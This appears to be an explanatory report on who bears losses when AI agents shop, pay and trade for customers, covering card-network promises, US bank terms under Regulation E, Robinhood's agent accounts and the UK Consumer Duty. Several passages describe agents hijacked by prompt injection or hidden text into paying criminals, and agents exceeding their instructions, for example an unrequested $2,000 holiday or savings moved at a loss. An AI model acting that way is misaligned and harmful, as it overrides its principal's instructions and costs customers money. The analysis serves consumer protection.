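The cover includes the full price and other reasonable charges resulting from the error. The company may reject a claim if the intent was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

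If a US shopper asked an agent for running shoes within a dollar budget, these terms would probably cover a purchase of hiking shoes, because anyone can verify that they aren't running shoes. The terms probably wouldn't cover running shoes in the wrong size if the shopper never stated her size, or an uncomfortable pair if she had asked only for "comfortable" ones. They also wouldn't cover overpriced running shoes within her budget that the agent bought because of an injected instruction, since that purchase matches the recorded intent.

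The promise is still valuable because it covers mistakes that ordinary chargebacks handle badly. American Express can also make it more easily because it runs the network and issues these cards itself, whereas Visa and Mastercard connect thousands of banks and would have to decide which bank paid. In October, American Express presented a framework for checking a customer's intent before the agent pays, according to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026). Catching errors at that stage would reduce the number of claims it had to pay.

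### How far do the networks' claims hold up?

Fortune (2026) described adoption of purchasing by AI agents in April as relatively limited, despite strong interest from Silicon Valley and Wall Street. The Paypers reports that Visa was piloting Intelligent Commerce Connect with partners including Amazon's AWS. The product gives businesses a single connection for accepting payments from agents.

The clearest example of live use is OpenAI's shopping wallet. It began accepting American Express's US cards in November for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, and on 4 December the two companies were extending it to the cheaper Plus plan, according to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026). The agent finds products and prepares the order, but the user can check the final basket and must confirm each purchase.

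This makes authentication much simpler, but it makes the American Express promise ambiguous. If the agent puts hiking shoes in the basket and the shopper confirms without looking closely, her authenticated intent could be her original request or the basket she approved. If it is the basket, the promise covers only errors after she confirms, which should be rare. The full terms need to settle which one counts.

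Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) claims that cryptographic proof of an agent's identity and intent can reduce fraud and minimise chargebacks from unauthorised transactions. This is plausible for fraud involving impostor bots or stolen credentials. But the "intent" a merchant can verify from the signature is mainly whether the agent intends to browse or pay, which doesn't establish that the customer wanted the item being bought.

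At the conference Pape covered, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant said a bank must confirm that it has the right human, the right agent, permission for the agent to act, and evidence that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. The networks can now confirm the first three well, at least for registered agents. For the fourth, they have only a spending limit, a description and sometimes a list of products. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) makes the same objection: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

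Shoppers seem to want to keep some of that judgement. According to PYMNTS, 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout with a $300 purchase. On the panel in November, a New York enforcement attorney proposed that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the cost on the company best able to improve the agent, and it would work well when an agent authorized to buy running shoes buys hiking shoes instead. It would do little for a shopper who gave vague instructions, because the provider could say the agent had followed them.

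## Wells Fargo's November 2026 terms: who bears the loss from a customer's own agent

Some customers give an agent their bank login so it can shop, pay bills and move savings. Transfers from a bank account don't carry the chargeback rights that card networks provide. If the agent makes a mistake, whether the customer can recover the money depends on payments law and the bank's terms. Under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo treats whatever an outside agent does as the customer's own act. US law overrides those terms in some cases, but probably not when an agent simply misreads or exceeds its instructions.

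### From blocking agents to rewriting terms

In mid-October JPMorgan Chase said it would block AI agents from client accounts until it had built its own tools to protect customers, because thousands of "rogue agents" might otherwise get in. Citi said it didn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. Bank of America was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that regulators privately welcomed these restrictions.

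On 22 October Axios reported that large banks had found outside agents at work in customers' accounts, some of them apparently going beyond their users' instructions. Beliūnas (2026) notes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that banks had started blocking agents about a week earlier, and that nobody had verified the report's most alarming claims by 26 October. One of the Axios reporters said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had simply given an agent their username and password, which the bank's terms forbid. The customer had authorised these agents even though the bank had not, and under US law the customer's authorisation usually decides who bears the loss.

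JPMorgan changed its terms on 27 October, and Bank of America warned customers the same day not to give agents their login details. Citi and PNC changed their terms in the week before Wells Fargo's took effect, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message, as Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna*.

### What Wells Fargo's customers agreed to

The new Section 15 of Wells Fargo's online agreement covers "Third-Party Artificial Intelligence Agents or Agentic AI". An agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", according to the extracts in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026). The bank doesn't monitor what agents do, and the customer bears the risk even if someone has manipulated the agent, for example by prompt injection. The definition of an agent is wide enough to include a scheduled bookkeeping script.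 The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), uses milder wording, saying that requests from an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

A customer who wants to stop using an agent has to revoke its access, keep evidence that she did, and show that evidence to the bank on request. She remains responsible for the agent until she has told the bank. A spokesperson told American Banker that customers can grant and revoke an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do. But a screenshot of a customer disconnecting an agent doesn't prove that the AI company deleted her password. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can show that she told the agent to stop but it kept going.

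Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets a customer appoint a delegate, such as a bookkeeper. All the delegate's actions count as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", until the customer tells the bank to remove the delegate and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act. But a delegate has a separate username and password, and the customer can limit what the delegate may do. An agent that uses the customer's own password has neither safeguard, so Wells Fargo has applied this liability rule to such agents without the controls that made it tolerable. The bank has reserved the right to make customers register their agents, which could eventually provide some of those controls.

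### How other banks' terms compare

| Bank | Can an outside agent use the account? | Who bears the loss under the terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Possibly, but the bank may block it or require registration | The customer, until she tells the bank she has revoked access |
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer, even if the agent does something she didn't intend |
| Citi | No, though some data-sharing services can read account information | The customer, even if someone hacks the agent |
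| Truist, from 14 January 2027 | Only by a method the bank has approved, and it has approved none | Possibly the customer, until she changes her login details or tells the bank |

Blocking agents protects customers better than a liability clause because it can prevent the loss. However, it also stops customers from using an agent that would have worked well, and it succeeds only if the bank recognises the agent. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* lets the bank refuse instructions it believes an agent submitted, but Truist's head of enterprise payments doubts that the bank could recognise such instructions. Banks that ban agents have therefore also written terms for the ones they fail to detect.

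Truist has the most practical rule on revocation. A bank can see when a customer changes her password, so neither she nor the bank needs evidence from the AI company.

### What is an unauthorised transfer?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what US consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The rules cover most electronic payments from consumers' accounts, but not business accounts, ordinary wire transfers or share purchases through a broker.

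If a thief steals a customer's debit card or login, the limit on her liability depends on how quickly she reports it.

| When the customer reports | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit on transfers after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented |

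Suppose a thief takes $300 in the first two days after a customer learns of the theft and $1,700 over the following week, before she reports it. She bears $500 of the loss if the bank can show that a prompt report would have prevented the later transfers. Carelessness, such as writing her PIN on the card, doesn't raise the limits on her liability.

An exception applies if the consumer "furnished" her card or login to another person. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she notifies the bank that they no longer have permission. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, she is fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority she gave them. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker.

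It isn't clear how this exception applies to AI. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the customer gave her login to an organisation, the company that runs the agent, or that the agent is merely her tool, like a web browser, so she initiated the transfer herself. On either view, she would bear the loss from an ordinary mistake even if the agent isn't a person. According to Colliander, no court or regulator has decided the question yet.

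### Why can't the bank's terms override the law?

The Act forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. A contract can reduce a consumer's liability below the legal limits but can't raise it above them. In a lawsuit, the bank must also prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If a transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E, the bank therefore can't make the customer pay for it by "deeming" it authorised. Wells Fargo, JPMorgan and Truist acknowledge that their terms are subject to the law.

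The requirement to keep proof is especially weak for consumer accounts. Under Regulation E, the exception ends when the consumer notifies the bank, and she doesn't also have to prove she disconnected the agent. She should still keep a record of the notice in case the bank denies receiving it.

The terms matter more for Wells Fargo's business customers, who don't have the Regulation E limits and could lose the full amount. They may also discourage consumers from making valid claims. A consumer who reads that using an agent is "at your own risk" may not realise that the bank has to investigate if she reports a transfer as unauthorised. It normally has ten business days to do so, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

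### A $2,000 transfer under four sets of facts

The table covers four situations, two of which have two versions. In each, a customer has given an agent the login to her personal account at Wells Fargo, and $2,000 has left the account by ordinary electronic transfer. The recipient won't return the money, and the customer reports the loss within two business days of discovering it.

| What happened | Wells Fargo's terms | Likely result under Regulation E |
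|---|---|---|
| Misread: she asks the agent to pay her landlord, and it pays her previous one | She loses $2,000 | She loses $2,000 |
| Exceeded: she lets it pay bills up to $500, and it buys a $2,000 holiday she didn't ask for | She loses $2,000 | She probably loses $2,000 |
| Hijacked: a criminal steals her login from the AI company and uses it | Unclear, because her agent didn't send the instruction | She loses at most $50 |
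| Hijacked: hidden text makes her own agent pay a criminal | She loses $2,000 | Undecided |
| Revoked: the agent pays after she has cut it off and told the bank | The bank bears the loss, if she can show proof | The bank bears the loss |
| Revoked: the agent pays after she has cut it off but not told the bank | She loses $2,000 | She probably loses $2,000 |

In the misreading case, the customer chose the agent, gave it access and asked it to make a payment, so it is hard to call the transfer unauthorised. Her best chance of recovering the money is a claim against the AI company, but its terms may also exclude liability. When the agent exceeds its authority, the commentary supports the bank more explicitly. She could argue that the commentary was written with relatives and colleagues in mind, not software, but a court would have to accept a distinction that Regulation E doesn't make.

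The two hijackings look alike to the customer but could have opposite outcomes. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when the thief got the login by fraud or robbery, and the customer never gave the thief hers. That should protect her even though Citi's terms make customers bear the loss when an AI tool leaks their login.

When hidden text manipulates the agent, the payment instruction still comes from software the customer gave access to her account. If a forged invoice fooled her bookkeeper into making a payment, she would normally bear the loss. She could reply that a hijacked agent is more like a stolen login, since the criminal chose both the amount and the recipient. Both arguments are plausible, and the answer will matter a lot because banks can't expect agents to resist every injection.

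A customer who cancels the agent in its own app but forgets to tell the bank is in a weak position, because the exception lasts until she notifies the bank, even if she has already withdrawn the agent's permission. She should therefore tell the bank first and change her password at the same time.

Courts may take years to settle these questions. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. But Wells Fargo's May agreement bars class actions and sends most disputes to private arbitration, where a decision about one $2,000 transfer wouldn't bind anyone else.

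### A warning from the banks' own trade body

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, identified the problem before any of these banks changed their terms. In autumn 2025 it held a two-day symposium with banks, AI developers, regulators and consumer advocates. Its *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concluded that the law's general limit on liability "may not apply when agents are involved", and that customers might have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

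The association thought new legislation was unlikely soon and might not be necessary. It suggested private rules that would bind AI developers, merchants and banks. Card networks provide a precedent, since they voluntarily relieve cardholders of all liability for unauthorised transactions. But the networks pay for this with the fees they charge merchants, and transfers between bank accounts don't bring in comparable fees. The association also worried that agents looking for lower costs might send payments through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), where customers might have fewer protections.

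The cost of covering mistakes might still be modest. If agents sent one transfer in 1,000 to the wrong place, the average transfer was $200, and nobody recovered any of the money, covering the losses would cost 20 cents a transfer. AI companies or banks could charge that much openly. The cost might be many times higher if criminals learned to hijack agents in large numbers, and nobody has published loss figures that would allow a better estimate. The association's proposal seems workable for ordinary mistakes but much riskier for fraud.

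The banks' terms do the opposite of what the association suggested. They put the loss on customers, who can't inspect or repair the agent, and place no obligation on the AI companies that can.

### Security or cheap deposits?

The banks have sound security reasons to be cautious because they haven't vetted the companies that store their customers' passwords. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, and worries that customers may not be able to trace funds an agent has moved. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, told Wired that it was reasonable for banks to act now, although most people don't yet know what agents are.

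Critics suspect banks are also protecting cheap deposits. US checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, so $10,000 earns $10 a year, compared with $400 at 4%. Most people don't bother to move their spare cash, but an agent could do it for them daily. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimated that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would have to spend $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profits, to pay 3% on deposits that now earn nothing. That is an upper limit, because customers need some of this money for everyday payments and not all of them would use an agent.

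The banks have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits elsewhere. Citi's new terms for outside agents don't apply to its own agents. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are locking out other companies' agents while building their own.

Both motives are probably real, and the banks' next step should show how much each matters. A bank worried only about security would let customers give an agent limited, revocable permission to move money, including to a rival. If a safe method exists and banks still let outside agents only read balances, the critics' explanation will look much stronger. Beliūnas says the banks are negotiating to sell AI companies access, and that some are helping to design an official connection for Meta's agent. The evidence so far doesn't settle which motive matters more.

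*Tell Big Banks*, a petition from the campaign site Civic Shout, supports part of the banks' position. It asks banks to require a customer's explicit approval before an agent moves money. It also demands immediate revocation and clear procedures for handling losses, neither of which the new terms offer.

### Limited access instead of a password

Banks can already share account information more safely by giving a company a token for the accounts the customer chooses. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* (2024), the customer can end the sharing by telling the bank the company's name and the accounts involved. Because the bank controls the connection, it has its own record of when the sharing ended, so it has little reason to ask the customer to keep proof.

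Citi allows read-only access of this kind. That suits an agent that tracks spending, but an agent that pays bills also needs to move money. A bank could give that agent a token limited to, say, $500 a payment and $1,000 a month, and usable only for payees the customer has approved. These limits would have stopped the $2,000 transfer in all four situations, although the agent could still have lost smaller amounts.

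The UK has gone further. Its competition authority required the nine largest banks to let licensed firms move money between a customer's own accounts under a standing consent, with limits on each payment and on the total over a period. The money can go to a savings account at another bank, and US banks fear that agents will make such transfers. In the UK and EU, if a licensed firm initiates a payment that the customer didn't authorise, her bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day, and can then claim the money from the firm if the firm was at fault.

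Limiting an agent's access would not settle who is liable in the US. The exception for people the customer has given access could apply to a token just as it does to a password, so the customer might still bear a $400 loss from a mistake the agent made within its limits. But that loss is easier to absorb than an emptied account, and AI companies could insure against it more easily. The US banks that are blocking agents should offer limited access before they rely on terms that make customers pay.

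### California's inquiry

In December, California began examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents use their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on 8 December. The inquiry does not itself establish that any bank broke the law.

The terms could comply with Regulation E and still be unfair. Even if federal law leaves a customer to bear her agent's mistakes, a state might object to the demand for proof of revocation, or to wording that leads her to think she has no rights when someone steals her login. The federal Act lets states give consumers more protection than it does. But the largest banks hold national charters and often argue that federal banking law overrides state rules, so they could challenge any order resulting from the inquiry.

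## Robinhood's agent accounts: duties to retail customers

Robinhood, a stockbroker, started opening accounts for outside AI agents five months before large US banks began blocking them. These accounts give agents a kind of limited access that banks could also offer, instead of letting customers share their passwords. The customer puts some money in a separate account, and the agent can trade only with that money. This limits her losses but doesn't make the trades suitable for her. Whether anyone must check their suitability depends on the agent's role, which could be carrying out her orders, recommending investments or managing her money.

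### A separate account for the agent

Robinhood (2026) launched the accounts on 27 May for customers who already had an agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT. Customers get a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. A companion product gives the agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. The trading account had no spending limit setting at launch, so the agent could spend up to the amount the customer had deposited.

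On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced its own agents inside its app. Customers approve each trade by default but can turn approvals off. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), they can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. Agents could at first trade only shares, but the comparison site Finder reports that they can now trade options and crypto too.

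Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and some seemed to use them mainly for research, according to The Information. By late September the total was over 150,000, or about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers. Roberts reported that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. But Robinhood's own figure includes every use of its tools, such as looking up a share price, so the number of trades is probably far smaller.

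The separation has gaps that a bank should close before copying it. A connected agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers and past orders, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. An injected instruction could therefore leak data about money the agent can't trade with. Whether the customer saw a preview of each order also seems to have depended on the agent at first. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating and placing an order, and warns that an agent told not to ask for confirmation can trade without it.

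The shutoff is also weaker than it looks. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* sets terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, and customers' terms may differ. Under the agreement, switching the agent off doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. The customer also still owns whatever the agent bought, so if prices are falling she has to decide quickly whether to sell. The agreement also allows margin accounts, in which the customer borrows to invest and can lose more than she deposited, so a bank that wants to limit losses to the deposit has to rule out borrowing.

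Robinhood's terms make the customer bear all the risk of the agent's orders. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that this includes trades made with approvals turned off. Wells Fargo's terms put losses on customers in much the same way, but a Robinhood customer decides beforehand how much money to put at risk.

### Three services in one conversation

Suppose a customer has put $5,000 in an agent account and sends the agent three messages. The first is "Buy $200 of Ford stock", and the agent buys it. In the second, she asks what to do with the rest of the money. The agent looks at her other holdings and suggests a specific fund of chip-maker stocks. In the third, she replies, "Fine, run it for me and change things when you think best."

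The agent first executed an order, then recommended a product, and then managed money at its own discretion. A firm that provides these services has different duties at each stage, even though the chat window looks the same throughout.

| Service | US duties | EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| Execute her order | Seek the best terms reasonably available | The same, plus a check of her knowledge and experience for complex products |
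| Recommend a fund | Regulation Best Interest | Assess whether the fund suits her |
| Manage the account | Usually an investment adviser's fiduciary duty, for as long as it manages the money | Assess whether the service and each decision suit her |

Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since June 2020, applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction or strategy to a retail customer. The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given her finances, goals and tolerance for risk. It must also disclose the important facts about the relationship, address its conflicts of interest, and maintain compliance procedures. The duty applies at the time of the recommendation, and the broker doesn't have to monitor the investment afterwards unless it has agreed to.

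Regulation Best Interest doesn't define "recommendation". Regulators ask whether a message amounts to a call to action and how closely the firm has tailored it to the customer. General information about chip makers would probably not qualify, but naming a fund to a customer based on their portfolio probably would. The SEC treats a broker with unlimited discretion over an account as an investment adviser, with a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first.

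EU law requires a suitability assessment for both personal recommendations and discretionary management. The firm must find out about the customer's knowledge and experience, her objectives, and how much she can afford to lose. If she orders ordinary listed shares on her own initiative, the firm can skip both this assessment and a simpler check of her knowledge. A firm that uses an automated system remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment under EU rules.

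Robinhood's sample prompts show how easily an agent can move between these services. In one, the agent buys $100 of a stock whenever it falls at least 2% in a day, which requires almost no judgement. In another, the agent builds a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain and chooses every investment itself. The customer decides on each of the agent's proposals when approvals are on, but turning them off can convert a series of recommendations into discretionary management.

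A bank could control this change through the agent's entitlements. The order tool would accept only a security and an amount the customer had specified. The recommendation tool would work only if the bank held a current record of her finances and goals, and discretionary trading would need a separate signed agreement. The model then couldn't start managing her money just because she typed "run it for me".

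### Is the agent an adviser or a tool?

Robinhood says that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent's suggestion is much like one who asks the internet or a friend. It adds in *Put institutional power to work* that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents.

This argument is fairly convincing for an agent the customer brought herself, because she chose it, another company runs it, and Robinhood receives only the resulting order. But it can leave her with no one who accepts a duty to check whether the trades suit her. The AI company might count as an investment adviser if it is paid for personalised advice about securities, though it would probably argue that it sells a general-purpose tool.

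The argument is much weaker for Robinhood's own agent. Robinhood picks the available models, connects them to the customer's portfolio and puts the result in its app. Its employee terms call the agent a "first-party experience", yet make the user solely responsible for deciding whether an investment is suitable. Robinhood would probably have difficulty defending itself on the grounds that another company's model wrote the suggestion, just as a broker would if it paid an outside analyst to write personal suggestions for its customers.

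US securities law voids contract terms that waive compliance with its rules, so a disclaimer can't settle what duties Robinhood owes its customers. If the agent's suggestion counts as Robinhood's recommendation, Regulation Best Interest applies whatever the customer agreed to. Roberts describes the law on agent trading as still evolving, so firms shouldn't assume that either view will win.

Robinhood has a conflict of interest because it earns money from trading, so an agent that trades often can be good for the company even if it is bad for the customer. Robinhood also offers its agents extra data for $5 to $30 a month. A $10 monthly subscription costs 12% a year on a $1,000 account, which few investment strategies could be expected to earn back. FINRA has warned that badly designed reward functions could lead agents to make decisions that hurt investors, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood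 lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

### What the UK Consumer Duty requires

The UK's Consumer Duty depends less on whether an agent gives advice than Regulation Best Interest and the EU suitability rules do. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and since July 2023 it has applied to products on sale. It also covers ordinary savings accounts, which the other two sets of rules do not, because cash deposits aren't securities.

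Under the Duty, a firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA looks at four areas: whether the product suits the people it is meant for, whether it offers fair value for the price, whether customers can understand what they are told, and whether they get adequate support. Firms must also monitor the results customers get.

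Firms have to consider vulnerable customers at every stage. The FCA defines them as people whose circumstances, such as illness, bereavement, low savings or difficulty with numbers, make them especially susceptible to harm. A customer can become vulnerable after giving an agent its instructions.

The Duty holds firms to what they could reasonably have done. It doesn't guarantee that nobody loses money, and customers may take risks they understand and accept. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

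### A better rate and a £173 penalty

Suppose a customer tells her bank's agent to keep her savings "in the best rate". She has £20,000 in a fixed-rate account that pays 3.5% and has six months left. The agent moves the money to another of the bank's accounts, which pays 4.2%. Closing the first account early costs her 90 days' interest.

The higher rate earns her an extra £70 over the six months, but the penalty is £173, so she loses £103. The new account would have needed a rate above about 5.2% to make the move worthwhile, and she could have avoided the penalty by waiting six months.

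The agent followed her instruction, but the bank would still find it hard to defend the result under the Duty. The harm was foreseeable because the penalty was in the bank's product terms. Its inclusion there doesn't show that she understood the cost, since nobody showed her the penalty when the agent made the move. If the agent did the same to 5,000 customers, they would lose more than £500,000 in total, and many might never notice.

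The bank should refund the £103 or restore the old account, then look for other customers with the same problem. To prevent a repeat, ordinary code should calculate the gain after penalties and block any move that leaves the customer worse off. If the old account is at another bank and the agent can't confirm its terms, it should ask her before moving anything.

Moving a customer's savings can also harm her even when there is no penalty. Suppose she told the bank in March that she had lost her job, and in April the agent moves her savings to an account that requires 90 days' notice. She earns more interest but can't pay her rent. The bank could use what she told it to prevent this, by blocking any automatic move that reduces a vulnerable customer's access to her money and having a member of staff call her. The agent needs only an instruction not to make such moves, so the bank doesn't have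 to tell it about her redundancy.

### When the customer brings the agent

The bank's position changes if an outside agent closes the fixed-rate account.

| | The bank's own agent | An agent the customer brought |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of account | The bank answers for how the agent chooses | The bank answers for its accounts, not for the agent's choice |
| Penalty | The bank must prevent foreseeable harm from the move | The bank must make the penalty clear, ideally in a form the agent can read |
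| Vulnerable customer | The agent's design must allow for her needs | The bank must still support her, but may not know an agent is acting |
| Likely remedy | The bank compensates her | She may have to claim against the AI company |

The bank still has duties in the second case because the savings account is its product. When the agent makes its request, the bank's system could state the £173 cost and ask the customer to confirm in the bank's app. This would give her the same protection as a customer who closes the account by hand. But the Duty forbids unreasonable barriers to switching, so the bank shouldn't use repeated warnings to keep her deposit.

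The AI company owes her the Consumer Duty only if it carries out an activity the FCA regulates. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come within the FCA's rules as their agents start to arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products may need authorisation at launch and others only after they change. This test is difficult to apply because a product can cross the regulatory boundary when a customer asks a different question, as the three messages to the trading agent show.

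### What is in force and what the FCA has proposed

The FCA commissioned a review of AI in retail finance from Sheldon Mills in January 2026 and published it on 6 July. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, the review concluded that the existing rules are broadly sound but may come under strain as customers delegate more to AI. It makes seven recommendations to the FCA's board and executives, including to adapt the boundary of what the FCA regulates and to "enable the foundations for agentic finance".

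The FCA appears to have taken up the second of these in October. It plans to develop a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). All four matter in the savings example, where the bank needs to know which agent is asking, whether the customer let it close accounts, who pays if it makes a mistake, and whether the transfer followed her instruction. A common approach to identity and authority would help most with outside agents, because each bank now has to work these out separately.

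| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consumer Duty | In force |
| Senior managers regime | In force |
| FCA expectations for agents, 24 November | Published, based on existing rules |
| Mills Review | Recommendations, not rules |
| Review of the regulatory boundary | Promised in July, within three to six months |
| Agentic finance framework | Planned, not in force |

A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the FCA to clarify how the Duty applies to autonomous AI without changing the Duty itself. Since the FCA plans no new rules for AI, the framework may be guidance or shared technical standards. Firms shouldn't wait for the framework, because the Duty already covers the £173 penalty.

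### Helping inactive customers without steering them

The case for letting agents act is strongest for people who never move their money. A customer who keeps £20,000 at 1% when she could earn 4.5% misses out on £700 a year in interest. Insurance News' *AI agents to be ‘powerful gatekeepers’* reports that the Mills Review also identifies a benefit in insurance. Only 30% of UK adults have life or income protection cover, and an agent with information about a customer's circumstances could point out gaps.

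The same article reports the FCA's concern that agents will influence which products people see and how they compare them. Whoever controls the customer's screen may gain a competitive advantage, according to Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review*. If the bank's agent ignores a rival's 4.5% account and moves the £20,000 from an account paying 1% to the bank's own 3.9% account, the customer gains £580 a year but misses out on another £120.

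The customer is much better off than if she had done nothing, so banning such agents would be a mistake. The Duty doesn't generally require a bank to sell its rivals' products. But the bank has to tell her that the agent considers only the bank's own accounts, and it can't advertise the service as finding the best rate. The bank can detect steering among its own products by comparing the agent's choices with those of a simple program that has no data on which accounts are most profitable. Outside agents need a similar check, because their developers may take commission from the banks the agents choose.

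Consent is harder to fix than disclosure. The customer agreed to a goal, "the best rate", and not to closing a particular account on a particular day. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. For savings, the bank can turn the goal into conditions that software can check:

- The move must gain her at least £50 after penalties and tax.
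- At least £3,000 must stay available the same day.
- No bank may hold more than the £120,000 that the UK's deposit guarantee covers.
- She gets a day's notice and can refuse.

With these conditions, standing consent seems reasonable for moves between easy-access accounts, because she can reverse them. The agent should still ask before it breaks a fixed term or takes money out of a tax-free account, because she may not be able to put the money back on the same terms. She should confirm her instructions every year, or sooner if her circumstances change.

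A goal such as "grow my money" can't be reduced to conditions in the same way. No one can calculate in advance whether a fund of chip makers will do better than cash, and the right amount of risk depends on what she can afford to lose. A firm whose agent invests towards that goal should assess suitability first and leave trade approvals on until it has.
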